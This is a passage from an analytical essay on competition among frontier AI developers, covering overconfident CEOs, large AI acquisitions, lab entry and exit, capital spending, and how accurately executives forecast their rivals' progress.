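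Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found much the same for 1993 to 2003, using both stock options and press descriptions to measure overconfidence. Companies with overconfident chief executives spent more on research and got more patents and citations per research dollar, though only in innovative industries. Their share prices were also more volatile.

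A board might therefore have good reason to choose an overconfident CEO for an AI company and watch the CEO's acquisitions more closely. But patents are an imperfect measure of useful discoveries, and neither study shows whether the extra research benefited society overall. Some of a company's patents may also be ones its rivals would otherwise have won, as in Loury's races for a single prize.

### What buyers have paid in AI

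Three large AI deals show how far this research applies to AI acquisitions. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work and took some colleagues with him. The price valued the whole company at about $29 billion, 2.1 times its $13.8 billion valuation 13 months earlier. Scale's customers had included some of Meta's main rivals. After the deal, OpenAI wound down its work with Scale, Reuters reported that Google planned to do the same, and Scale cut 14% of its staff.

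In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by former Apple designer Jony Ive. The deal valued io at about $6.5 billion, including the 23% that OpenAI already owned, and OpenAI paid in its own shares. io had not released a product. It had about 55 employees, so the valuation came to nearly $120 million per employee. In February 2026, OpenAI told a court that it would not ship its first device before the end of February 2027.

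Also in February 2026, the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, by exchanging shares. Elon Musk controlled both companies. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which made it the largest merger on record at the time. Within about ten days, two of xAI's co-founders announced that they were leaving.

### Why these prices don't yield a premium

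The hubris studies calculate premiums from the target's market price, and none of the three targets had one. Scale's valuation from its last funding round is a poor substitute because a few investors had set it a year earlier, such rounds usually price shares with special rights, and the company had grown since. The doubling of its valuation in 13 months could reflect a large premium, rapid growth or both. De Bodt and colleagues also note that buyers' shares tend to fall mainly when the target is publicly traded, so findings from takeovers of listed companies may not apply to private ones.

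Payment in shares makes the headline price hard to interpret. If OpenAI's shares were worth only 60% of the value it put on them, each $1 billion of shares it paid for io cost its existing owners $600 million. Buyers may choose to pay this way because their shares are overpriced. Eckbo, Makaew and Thorburn (2025) describe how a company with temporarily overpriced shares could outbid a buyer that would run the target more efficiently. An executive who does this recognizes that his company's shares are overpriced, which is the opposite of hubris. But Malmendier and Tate found that even overconfident chief executives are willing to pay in shares when the market values their companies highly, so payment in shares does not rule out hubris.

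For SpaceX and xAI, the $250 billion figure matters less than the ratio between the two valuations. xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company, and would have received the same share at valuations of $100 billion for SpaceX and $25 billion for xAI. SpaceX's other shareholders overpaid if xAI contributed less than a fifth of the combined value. An investor who owned the same percentage of both companies would neither gain nor lose. Because Musk was on both sides of the deal, the ratio may also be a poor guide to what an independent buyer would have paid.

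Many AI deals are also mainly a way to hire people. Microsoft hired leading staff and licensed technology from Inflection without acquiring the company, as Amazon did with Adept and Google with Character.AI. The new hires can resign, and part of the price may be their future pay. A researcher may also be worth much more at a company with plenty of computing power than at her previous start-up. A high price per employee can therefore reflect real synergy or the buyer's overestimate of what a few talented people can do.

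### What could be measured instead

The stock market's reaction to Meta's purchase of the Scale stake would reveal little about the deal, because the purchase was small relative to Meta's value. Meta was worth roughly $1.7 trillion at the time. If investors had thought all $14.3 billion was wasted, its shares should have fallen by only about 0.8%, which is within an ordinary day's movement. Researchers could learn more by pooling many such deals, as Malmendier and Tate did, though AI companies have made few of comparable size.

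When a company buys another for its employees, researchers could track how many of the important ones stay for two or three years and what the buyer paid for each one who did. When the buyer wanted a product, they could compare the planned release date and sales with the actual ones. Accounting write-downs, in which a company admits that an acquisition is worth less than it paid, would identify some bad deals, but they come late and depend partly on the judgment of the executives who made the purchase.

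The best evidence would be the forecasts that directors saw before they approved a deal. Suppose a company's board papers predicted that a newly bought team would produce a leading model in 12 months, and that similar forecasts for its last ten acquisitions had all been too optimistic. That pattern would be hard to explain as bad luck, but it wouldn't show whether the company had overrated the teams or its own ability to manage them. *Bidder Hubris and Founder Targets* (Nagarajan, Schlingemann and colleagues, 2012) draws a similar distinction between buyers who overestimate a target's value on its own and buyers who overestimate the gains from combining it with their own business.

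### Overpaying is different from neglecting rivals

A company can overpay for a target because it pays too much attention to its competitors. If Meta feared that OpenAI or Google would otherwise hire a research team, it might have offered more than the team was worth to keep it away from them. A company can also pay a fair price for a team and forget that rivals will respond by hiring equally good people. Whether AI developers overpay for acquisitions therefore does not show whether they neglect competition.

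The winner's curse comes closest to connecting CEO hubris and reference group neglect. A buyer who suffers from it ignores what other bidders' lower offers reveal about the target's value and forgets that she won because her estimate was the highest. Reference group neglect is a similar failure to think about selection, but it leads people to misjudge their chance of winning rather than the value of what they win.

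The Scale deal gave Meta's competitors an obvious reason to stop sharing sensitive work with Scale, which Meta now half owned. If Meta valued its stake on the assumption that they would remain Scale's customers, that would be response neglect. If Meta mainly wanted Wang and his colleagues, it may have expected to lose those customers and accepted that loss. The forecast of Scale's revenue that Meta used to set its offer would distinguish the two explanations.

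## Who has entered frontier AI, with how much money, and who has left

A dated list of the companies that tried to build leading AI models, with how much each raised and what happened to it, is a better guide to excess entry than the price of any one acquisition. The conclusion depends on which companies the list includes.

The table lists 17 of the best-known companies that set out to train general-purpose models from scratch that could compete with the best, and that had at least $100 million to do so or an owner able to supply that much. It includes only companies founded in 2023 or earlier, so that each has had about three years or more in which to fail. It leaves out labs that grew up inside established companies such as Meta and Alibaba, because those companies can enter or give up gradually, and outsiders can't easily tell when they did either.

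| Founded | Still training general models | Stopped, or narrowed their aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI | |
| 2019–2022 | Anthropic, Cohere, MiniMax, Zhipu | Adept, Aleph Alpha, Character.AI, Inflection |
| 2023 | DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot, StepFun, xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 01.AI, Baichuan |

The list is incomplete. It probably misses some companies that raised money and closed without attracting notice, so it likely understates how many have failed.

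### From DeepMind to the rush of 2023

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its backers pledged $1 billion but gave only a fraction of that. In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could take money from investors, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

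Ten of the 17 companies started between 2010 and 2022. The other seven started between March and July 2023, after ChatGPT showed how many people would use a chatbot. They were Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral in Paris and five Chinese companies. One of the five, DeepSeek, at first relied on money from its founder's hedge fund. It has since raised ¥50 billion, or about $7 billion, according to AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of June 2026* (2026).

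Founders who entered in 2023 were in a position similar to that of shipowners after a jump in freight rates. They had all seen the same opportunity, and most had to commit before they could see how many others would. Undercounting and response neglect would be most likely in such conditions. But a founder who expected six new rivals might still have gone ahead, so the timing alone doesn't show that anyone miscounted.

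Companies founded since then are too young for a failure rate, but they have started with much more money.

| Company | Founders came mainly from | First large funding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI | $124 million, May 2021 |
| Mistral (2023) | Google DeepMind and Meta | €105 million, June 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | OpenAI | $1 billion, September 2024 |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | OpenAI | $2 billion, July 2025 |
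| Mirendil (2026) | Google DeepMind and Anthropic | $200 million, June 2026 |
| Discovery Loop (2026) | Google | $1.2 billion, December 2026 |

Most founders came from the small group of people who had already trained frontier models, which fits the prediction from the laboratory games. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, is the main exception. Overplacement among insiders could produce this pattern, but it could also arise because investors refuse to fund anyone else or because few outsiders know how to do the work.

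### The research start-ups of 2026

Mirendil raised a further $1 billion in November 2026, five months after its launch. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company began with 20 researchers and engineers from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It aims to have AI agents do most of the engineering that large research teams now do. In October it announced that one researcher working with agents had trained a model from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million, including experiments and data.

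Whether Mirendil is a frontier developer is debatable. *Ex-Anthropic Researchers Are Raising Capital For New Startup at $1 Billion Valuation* (Hornstein, Gardizy and Muppidi) calls it a "neolab", a research-focused start-up, and places it among companies developing specialized models. Its research platform runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's models alongside its own, so it is a customer of companies it might later compete with. Discovery Loop has similar aims. Dean reports that its agents have completed more than 5,000 automated rounds of improvement on its models and infrastructure, and that it has begun sharing early results with a small group of companies.

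Other founders have chosen narrower aims. Two Stanford professors raised $110 million for Noeri, which adapts existing models to a company's own data and tasks (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). Miles Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was in talks in July to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery company that had no name or product (Dina, 2026, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*). Neither company belongs in a count of frontier developers, which are those trying to build the best general model. Counting every well-funded AI lab would add many more entrants and could easily make the frontier seem more crowded than it is.

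At least some investors have thought about the incumbents. Matt Bornstein and Malika Aubakirova of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that co-led Mirendil's first round, write in *Investing in Mirendil* (2026) that large general models need tens of billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of chips, that the big labs' advantage is growing, and that it makes sense for those labs to keep developing general capabilities. Simonsohn's eBay sellers, by contrast, neglected their competition when they crowded into the busiest hours.

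However, people who avoid one crowded area can end up crowding another. Mirendil, Discovery Loop and Recursive Superintelligence, another well-funded start-up, all hope to automate AI research, as does Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making self-improving AI its core business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. An investor who backed Mirendil to avoid competing with Anthropic may have underestimated how much the two companies' plans overlap.

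### Who has left

Six of the 17 companies have given up training general models to compete with the best ones. Most of the sums in the table come from press reports.

| Company | Money raised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | About $1.5 billion | Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 and paid about $650 million, mainly for a license |
| Adept | About $415 million | Amazon hired its leaders in June 2024 and paid about $330 million |
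| Character.AI | About $190 million | Google rehired its founders in August 2024 and paid about $2.7 billion for a license; the company went bankrupt in October 2026 |
| Aleph Alpha | A package it put at over $500 million | Turned in 2024 from competing on models to software that helps organizations use them |
| 01.AI | Undisclosed, at a valuation above $1 billion | Stopped training its largest models by early 2025 and built business products on others' models |
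| Baichuan | About $1 billion | Narrowed its work to medicine in 2025 |

Character.AI is the only one of the six to have gone bankrupt, but it had already bought out its investors at about two and a half times the price of its 2023 funding round. The money came from a license fee Google paid when it rehired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google to start the company. The remaining business ran a service that let people chat with invented characters, and it faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, it announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval.

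That bid is little more than 1% of what Google had paid two years earlier. But the company's attempt to reach the frontier had ended in 2024, when its founders left and it stopped trying to build leading models, and its early investors had made a profit. The bankruptcy hurt its creditors and remaining shareholders, and it is evidence more of the risks of companion chatbots than of how many frontier labs the market can support.

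The failure rate among the 17 listed companies depends on how failure is defined. Six (35%) abandoned the frontier, and one (6%) went bankrupt. The share whose investors lost money is unknown. Press reports suggest that Inflection's investors got back somewhat more than they put in and that Adept's roughly broke even. For most of the others, the value of the shares still depends on what the next buyer will pay.

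Ordinary start-ups do no better, since about half of new American firms closed within four years in the research that Hogarth and Karelaia cite. Companies backed by venture capital are a closer comparison. About three-quarters of them never return their investors' money, according to research by Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School reported in *The Venture Capital Secret* (Gage, 2012). A sample of 17 companies is too small for a precise comparison. If those 17 were a random draw from a larger group, that group's rate of abandonment could be anywhere from about 15% to 60%.

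The bankruptcy rate may also be low because developers' funding lasts a long time. If Discovery Loop spent $200 million a year and earned nothing, the money from its first round would last six years. Unprofitable restaurants and shops usually run out of money much sooner.

### What the largest companies are spending

Most of the money in frontier AI goes into data centers. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five technology companies may spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so their 2026 plans would increase their spending by about 80%.

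The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations bring in. They can still report large profits because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over its useful life, even though the company pays for it at once. A company that buys $100 billion of chips expected to last five years charges only about $20 billion a year against its profits. Negative free cash flow is therefore normal during a building boom, but it means further spending has to come from savings, borrowing or new shares.

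The AI division of SpaceX, which owns xAI, had $16.4 billion of capital spending and $7.56 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Its revenue a year earlier was $813 million. Part of the 2026 revenue came from Anthropic and Google, rivals that lease computing power from the division (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). InterCapital puts Anthropic's commitment at up to $45 billion through May 2029. A developer that rents out its data centers has some protection if its own models lose to competitors', as long as its tenants can keep paying.

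Adding these totals to what the labs have promised to spend would count some of the money twice. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. Some of that will pay for data centers that Amazon and others are building, so the same chips would appear in both sums. The capital spending also isn't all for frontier models. Amazon builds warehouses too, and every large cloud company rents computers to customers who have nothing to do with AI labs.

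The BIS estimated that about a third of such spending may be excess, but it used a model of a contest, not these accounts. They show that the spending is very large, but don't show that it is more than the market can reward.

### Founders who gain when their labs fail

For a well-known researcher, starting a lab can pay even if the lab has no chance of beating OpenAI. Suppose she earns $5 million a year at Google and gives up three years of pay, or $15 million, to found a company. If there is a one-in-five chance that a larger company will hire her team on terms worth $100 million to her, her expected payout is $20 million, which is $5 million more than she gave up.

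The deals of 2024 made this a realistic plan. Suleyman went from Inflection to running Microsoft's consumer AI business, and Shazeer returned to Google to help lead its Gemini models, reportedly making hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal. Neither clearly made a mistake by entering, but that doesn't show they foresaw these outcomes, since a founder who sincerely expected to win may be rescued by an offer he never planned for.

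Hiring of this kind can draw too many companies into the field even when founders don't neglect their competitors. Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back after he had left. Much of that sum was a transfer from Google's shareholders to Character.AI's, and other researchers could see that leaving had been profitable. The incentive to leave depends on large companies staying willing to pay, and later founders could misjudge that. If ten teams all expect Google, Microsoft or Meta to hire them but those companies will hire only three, the teams have undercounted their rivals for those deals.

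### Investors who buy a spread of tickets

Kleiner Perkins and Doerr Capital have invested in both Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Google or its parent, Alphabet, has also invested in both, and Alphabet already owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz has backed Mirendil, Character.AI, Mistral, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines.

Such an investor does not need to believe that any one of these labs will probably succeed. Suppose a fund puts $100 million into each of ten labs, each with a 5% chance of winning, and only one lab in the industry can win. At least nine of the ten will then fail. If the fund's stake in the winner would be worth $3 billion, its expected payout is $1.5 billion on the $1 billion it invested, with a 50% chance of losing everything.

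The founders may be less realistic than their backers. If only one of ten founders can win and each puts their own chance at 30%, their estimates are far too high overall, but a fund would still be right to finance all ten. The fund may even prefer founders who overrate their chances, if such founders work harder and turn down safer jobs. So a sensible spread of investments doesn't show that the people running the labs have judged their rivals well.

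An investor with stakes in several labs also has a reason for restraint that a single founder lacks. If Mirendil takes a customer from Discovery Loop, Kleiner Perkins gains on one holding and loses on the other. So it should fund fewer labs than separate investors would, unless it expects its labs to take most of their business from companies it has no stake in. Overlapping ownership could therefore reduce the business stealing that leads to excess entry.

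Some investors in new labs are also suppliers to the industry. Nvidia has invested in both Mirendil and Noeri, and it can sell chips to the cloud providers that serve them and their competitors. Google has invested in Mirendil and supplies it with cloud computing. A supplier can profit when more labs enter, even if most of them fail, so its investment is poor evidence that the field has room for another lab.

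The timing of funding gives some evidence of whether investors are paying to learn. Mirendil's backers put in $200 million first, and most of the capital came only after the company had trained its inexpensive model. This resembles what a careful gambler would want, a cheap trial before a larger commitment. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before it had released a product, which gave its investors less chance to stop after bad news, though a lab does not have to spend what it raises. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus in October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading. Adding up its funding rounds to measure waste would have overstated the amount it had used more than tenfold.

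### Late entrants that caught up

OpenAI and Google were ahead in early 2023, but newer companies have since built competitive models. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. In July 2025 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked xAI's Grok 4 first among all models. Founders and investors who thought it worth starting late therefore had a reasonable view of what was technically possible.

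People also remember these two companies because they succeeded, so a fairer comparison includes every company that started at the same time. Two of the seven companies founded in 2023 have left the frontier (29%), compared with four of the ten founded earlier (40%). The older companies have had longer to fail and both groups are very small, but there is no sign here that latecomers did worse.

Neither company was a typical start-up. Musk could raise billions of dollars on his reputation, and DeepSeek's parent had bought thousands of AI chips before American export controls made them hard to get. Their success doesn't mean an ordinary team with $200 million could have done the same.

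Reaching the frontier also doesn't guarantee a return. The published methods and falling costs that let DeepSeek catch up help later entrants too, and competition then pushes prices down. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is about 3.5% of the quarter's sales, and Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may have caused it. A founder could be right that she can build a model as good as OpenAI's but overlook that five others can too, which would leave none of them able to charge much for it.

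### Why the break-even test is not yet possible

Applying the private break-even benchmark requires knowing what the newest lab could expect to earn and spend. The closest available figures are the accounts of the two largest independent labs.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | About +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
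| Adjusted operating margin | +15% | −109% |

The table's figures come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, with Anthropic's dollar result calculated from its margin. The revenues aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This matters less for profit, since a company that reports the full sale also reports the partner's share as a cost. Together the two companies lost about $8.4 billion on this measure.

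Anthropic's result also depends on what one leaves out. Without the adjustments, it had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. That loss includes $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity, and the cost of computing power bought at high prices on short contracts. The company's net loss that quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because notes that convert into its shares had become more valuable. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion in the earlier filing, again mostly because the share price had risen.

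Even a clean operating loss can mislead when a company is growing this fast. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion to train a model that earns $15 billion the next year, after the cost of running it. That year the lab also spends $30 billion on a successor. It reports a loss of $15 billion, although the first model earned back one and a half times its training cost. Whether the lab is a good business depends on whether the successor earns more than $30 billion, which can't be learned in advance from quarterly accounts. Revenue and cost for each model, over the whole time customers use it, would be much more informative.

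The public information on other developers is worse. OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reported in June. The best annual figures for OpenAI come from a leak. According to capefearadvisors's *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, and close to half of its costs went to Microsoft. SpaceX reports results for xAI's models together with those for the X social network and the computers it leases out. Google doesn't report separately what its Gemini models cost and earn, and Mirendil has disclosed no revenue.

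The prices investors pay for AI companies imply that they expect large profits eventually. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI 100* (2026), a ranking of private AI companies published a week before the sale, puts the combined valuation of its hundred companies at around $3.5 trillion. If investors want 10% a year, those companies would eventually have to earn about $350 billion a year together, and more if the profits are slow to come. Many of the hundred sell products built on other companies' models, so frontier developers wouldn't have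 to earn all of this themselves.

High share prices could mean that the market has room for every current lab, or that shareholders are making the same mistake as the founders. Prices also reflect the prospects of the average company, but the benchmark concerns the last company to enter. Anthropic could be very profitable even if the newest lab had no realistic chance of covering its costs.

Complete accounts, once they exist, would show which companies lost money, but not whether they should have expected to. Judging that would require the forecasts each lab gave its investors when it raised money, including the market share it hoped to win. Those forecasts are private, so outsiders can't add them up.

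## What developers said and wrote about their rivals

Labs' forecasts to investors are mostly private, but pitch decks, speeches, leaked memos and court exhibits record some of what executives said about their rivals. A few of these statements are specific enough to score for accuracy. Scoring them fairly requires a date, a claim about relative position and a measure that the speaker didn't choose.

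Three rankings from November 2026 can serve as the measure. The index scores in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The Arena results come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) supplied the third ranking.

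| Ranking | What it measures | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge | Claude Fable 5.2 (65 points), GPT-6.2 Astra (62), Gemini 4 Carbon (60) |
| Arena | Users' votes between anonymous answers | Three Gemini 4 models, then Meta's Muse Wonder; Claude Fable 5.2 is seventh |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law | GPT-6.2 Astra |

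Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could each have truthfully claimed that month to have the best model. The differences are also small on Arena, where 24 points separate first place from seventh. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the first model to the seventh only about 53% of the time.

Adding up developers' estimates of their own chances of leading proves an error only if they all have the same ranking in mind. If three developers each put their chance at 60%, the total is 180%, but each may be thinking of the kind of work it does best.

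### Claims that rivals could not catch up

In the spring of 2023, Anthropic was trying to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* summarizes TechCrunch's report on the pitch deck, in which Anthropic proposed spending $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best at the time. Anthropic also told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

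The forecast is about models that come after 2026, so nobody can fully score it yet, and the evidence so far is mixed. The Decoder reported that in January 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the three best models on the Intelligence Index, with 50, 49 and 48 points. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the number of labs with a model above 50 points rose from two to six in the six weeks to mid-July. The newcomers were Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot and Z.AI, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only three points behind the leader.

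By October the leaders had widened their lead again, at least on a harder version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The gap between the best model and the best open-weights model, which anyone may download, had grown from 3 points to 12, though part of that growth may come from the new tests. Three weeks later Google's best score had risen from 50 to 60, above October's leading score. Google's recovery doesn't contradict Anthropic's forecast, because Google made one of the best models of 2025. To contradict the forecast, a lab from outside the leading group would have to catch up in 2027 or later.

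Anthropic does make one of the best models, so the deck is poor evidence of overplacement. It fits response neglect somewhat better. The $1 billion budget looks tiny beside the $205 billion that Alphabet alone may spend on infrastructure and equipment in 2026, and Anthropic has since raised far more than it asked for then. Its founders may not have foreseen how much rivals would spend in response, or they may have foreseen it and asked for what they thought they could get.

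In New Delhi in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India, asked Sam Altman whether an Indian start-up could build a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that powers ChatGPT. DailyAI quotes Altman as replying that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", though he added that it was a founder's job to try anyway.

Taken literally, Altman's remark was wrong. DeepSeek started that summer and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within two years, and by late 2026 OpenAI trailed Anthropic on one ranking and Google on another. When Altman returned to India in February 2025, he said that people might have taken the remark out of context and that he had meant the cost of staying at the frontier. Storyboard18, which reported this, describes the original remark as being about smaller teams with limited budgets. DeepSeek doesn't refute this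 narrower claim, because its parent was a hedge fund with thousands of AI chips. Nor are there any small teams among the labs that Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked third to seventh in September 2026, which were Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot, Z.AI and Google. The narrower claim has held up, but Altman spelled it out only after DeepSeek had contradicted the broader one.

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg predicted in July 2024 that their companies would take the lead. Musk posted that xAI would train the world's most powerful AI "by every metric" by that December. Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter that Meta expected its Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. Musk missed his date, but Grok 4 reached first place in July 2025, so he had overestimated xAI's speed more than its eventual rank. Meta's models didn't lead in 2025 and only came near the front in mid-2026. Of all these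 statements, Zuckerberg's looks most like overplacement, although one failed forecast could also be bad luck.

### Developers who ranked themselves too low

OpenAI's founders watched Google closely from the start. In a 2016 email reported by The Decoder (2024), Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In a July 2017 email to Musk, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for training, and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

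In the same email, Sutskever predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a neural network) by the end of the next month. Neither prediction came true. Sutskever was realistic about how far OpenAI was behind in hardware but far too optimistic about what it could achieve. A developer can therefore pay close attention to its rivals and still badly overestimate itself.

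By 2018 Musk had concluded that OpenAI was losing to Google. On January 31, Andrej Karpathy, who then worked for him at Tesla, sent him a chart showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Within the hour, Musk wrote to OpenAI's founders that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The next day he forwarded Karpathy's suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, and called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) quotes that line. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically.

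The claim about Tesla was wrong. OpenAI got its money from Microsoft instead, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT before Google had a chatbot on the market. Musk's 0% forecast is harder to judge because it was conditional. Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019 was arguably the dramatic change in resources that Musk had in mind, in which case the forecast was never tested. Musk had also said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately, but it got well ahead in language models with less than that.

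Musk's method of counting conference papers probably contributed to the error, because it measures how much a company publishes, and OpenAI needed only one approach that worked. He may not have been giving his best guess, either. He wanted OpenAI to join a company he ran, which gave him a reason to describe every other path as hopeless. He had also told Sutskever in 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and following that rule would have made him sound more pessimistic about OpenAI than he was.

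Altman later expressed a similar view in an October 2020 message, listed in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), writing that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". Four months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-3, then the most capable language model. Altman was right that OpenAI would need the money, since it went on to raise and spend far more. But he was comparing OpenAI with the rival that had impressed him most, and two years later Google was hurrying to catch up with OpenAI.

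In early April 2023, Google engineer Luke Sernau circulated a document inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out, and that open-source developers were overtaking both. Fortune (2023) named him as the author after the document leaked.

Sernau's forecast looked best in early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, but it looks worse now. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still held the top of the Intelligence Index, 12 points above the best open model. Voters on Arena notice the difference less, and the top Gemini model would beat Kimi K3, the highest-placed Chinese model, only about 56% of the time. Sernau was right that others could copy a leader's methods within a year or two, but he seems to have underestimated how quickly the leaders would advance.

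The Google employee's document is weak evidence of what the company believed. Patel and Ahmad (2023), who published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, warned that it was only his opinion and that they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later rejected its conclusions too.

### Alarm at Google and OpenAI

Google's managers declared a "code red" soon after ChatGPT came out, and Altman declared one at OpenAI three years later, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). Altman announced it in a memo on December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other work, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

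A company this alarmed has plainly noticed its competitor, but it does not necessarily rank itself low. In the same memo, Altman said that OpenAI would release a model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. This forecast about relative position came true, as GPT-5.2 was two points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on the January index. The lead lasted about a month. In February, Anthropic's next model took the top spot, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports.

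Altman was also more alarmed about customers than about test scores. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Gemini's monthly users had risen sharply to 650 million, and OpenAI hoped to raise another $100 billion. A developer can think it has the better model and still fear losing the market to a rival with billions of existing users. The memo is therefore evidence against undercounting and response neglect at OpenAI, at least by that date, but is barely relevant to overplacement.

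Google's earlier alarm is a more interesting sign of neglect because it implies surprise. Google had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, but that its version had too many problems at the time. If so, Google judged the technology correctly but failed to predict that a smaller company would release a flawed chatbot first and that the public would tolerate the flaws. Google would then have misjudged what a rival would do without misjudging the rival's ability. But Pichai gave this account three years afterward, and it makes Google look careful rather than slow.

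OpenAI's leaders worried about new entrants as well as Google. In October 2022 they discussed Reid Hoffman, an early backer who had helped found Inflection. Sutskever wrote that he felt betrayed by Hoffman's "founding a direct competitor", and the group was already considering whether to forbid investors from backing other labs.

### The argument that overinvesting is safer

Executives often defend their spending by saying that investing too little would be worse than investing too much. Pichai told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" for Google than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Google could find other uses for surplus computers. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too late would be worse.

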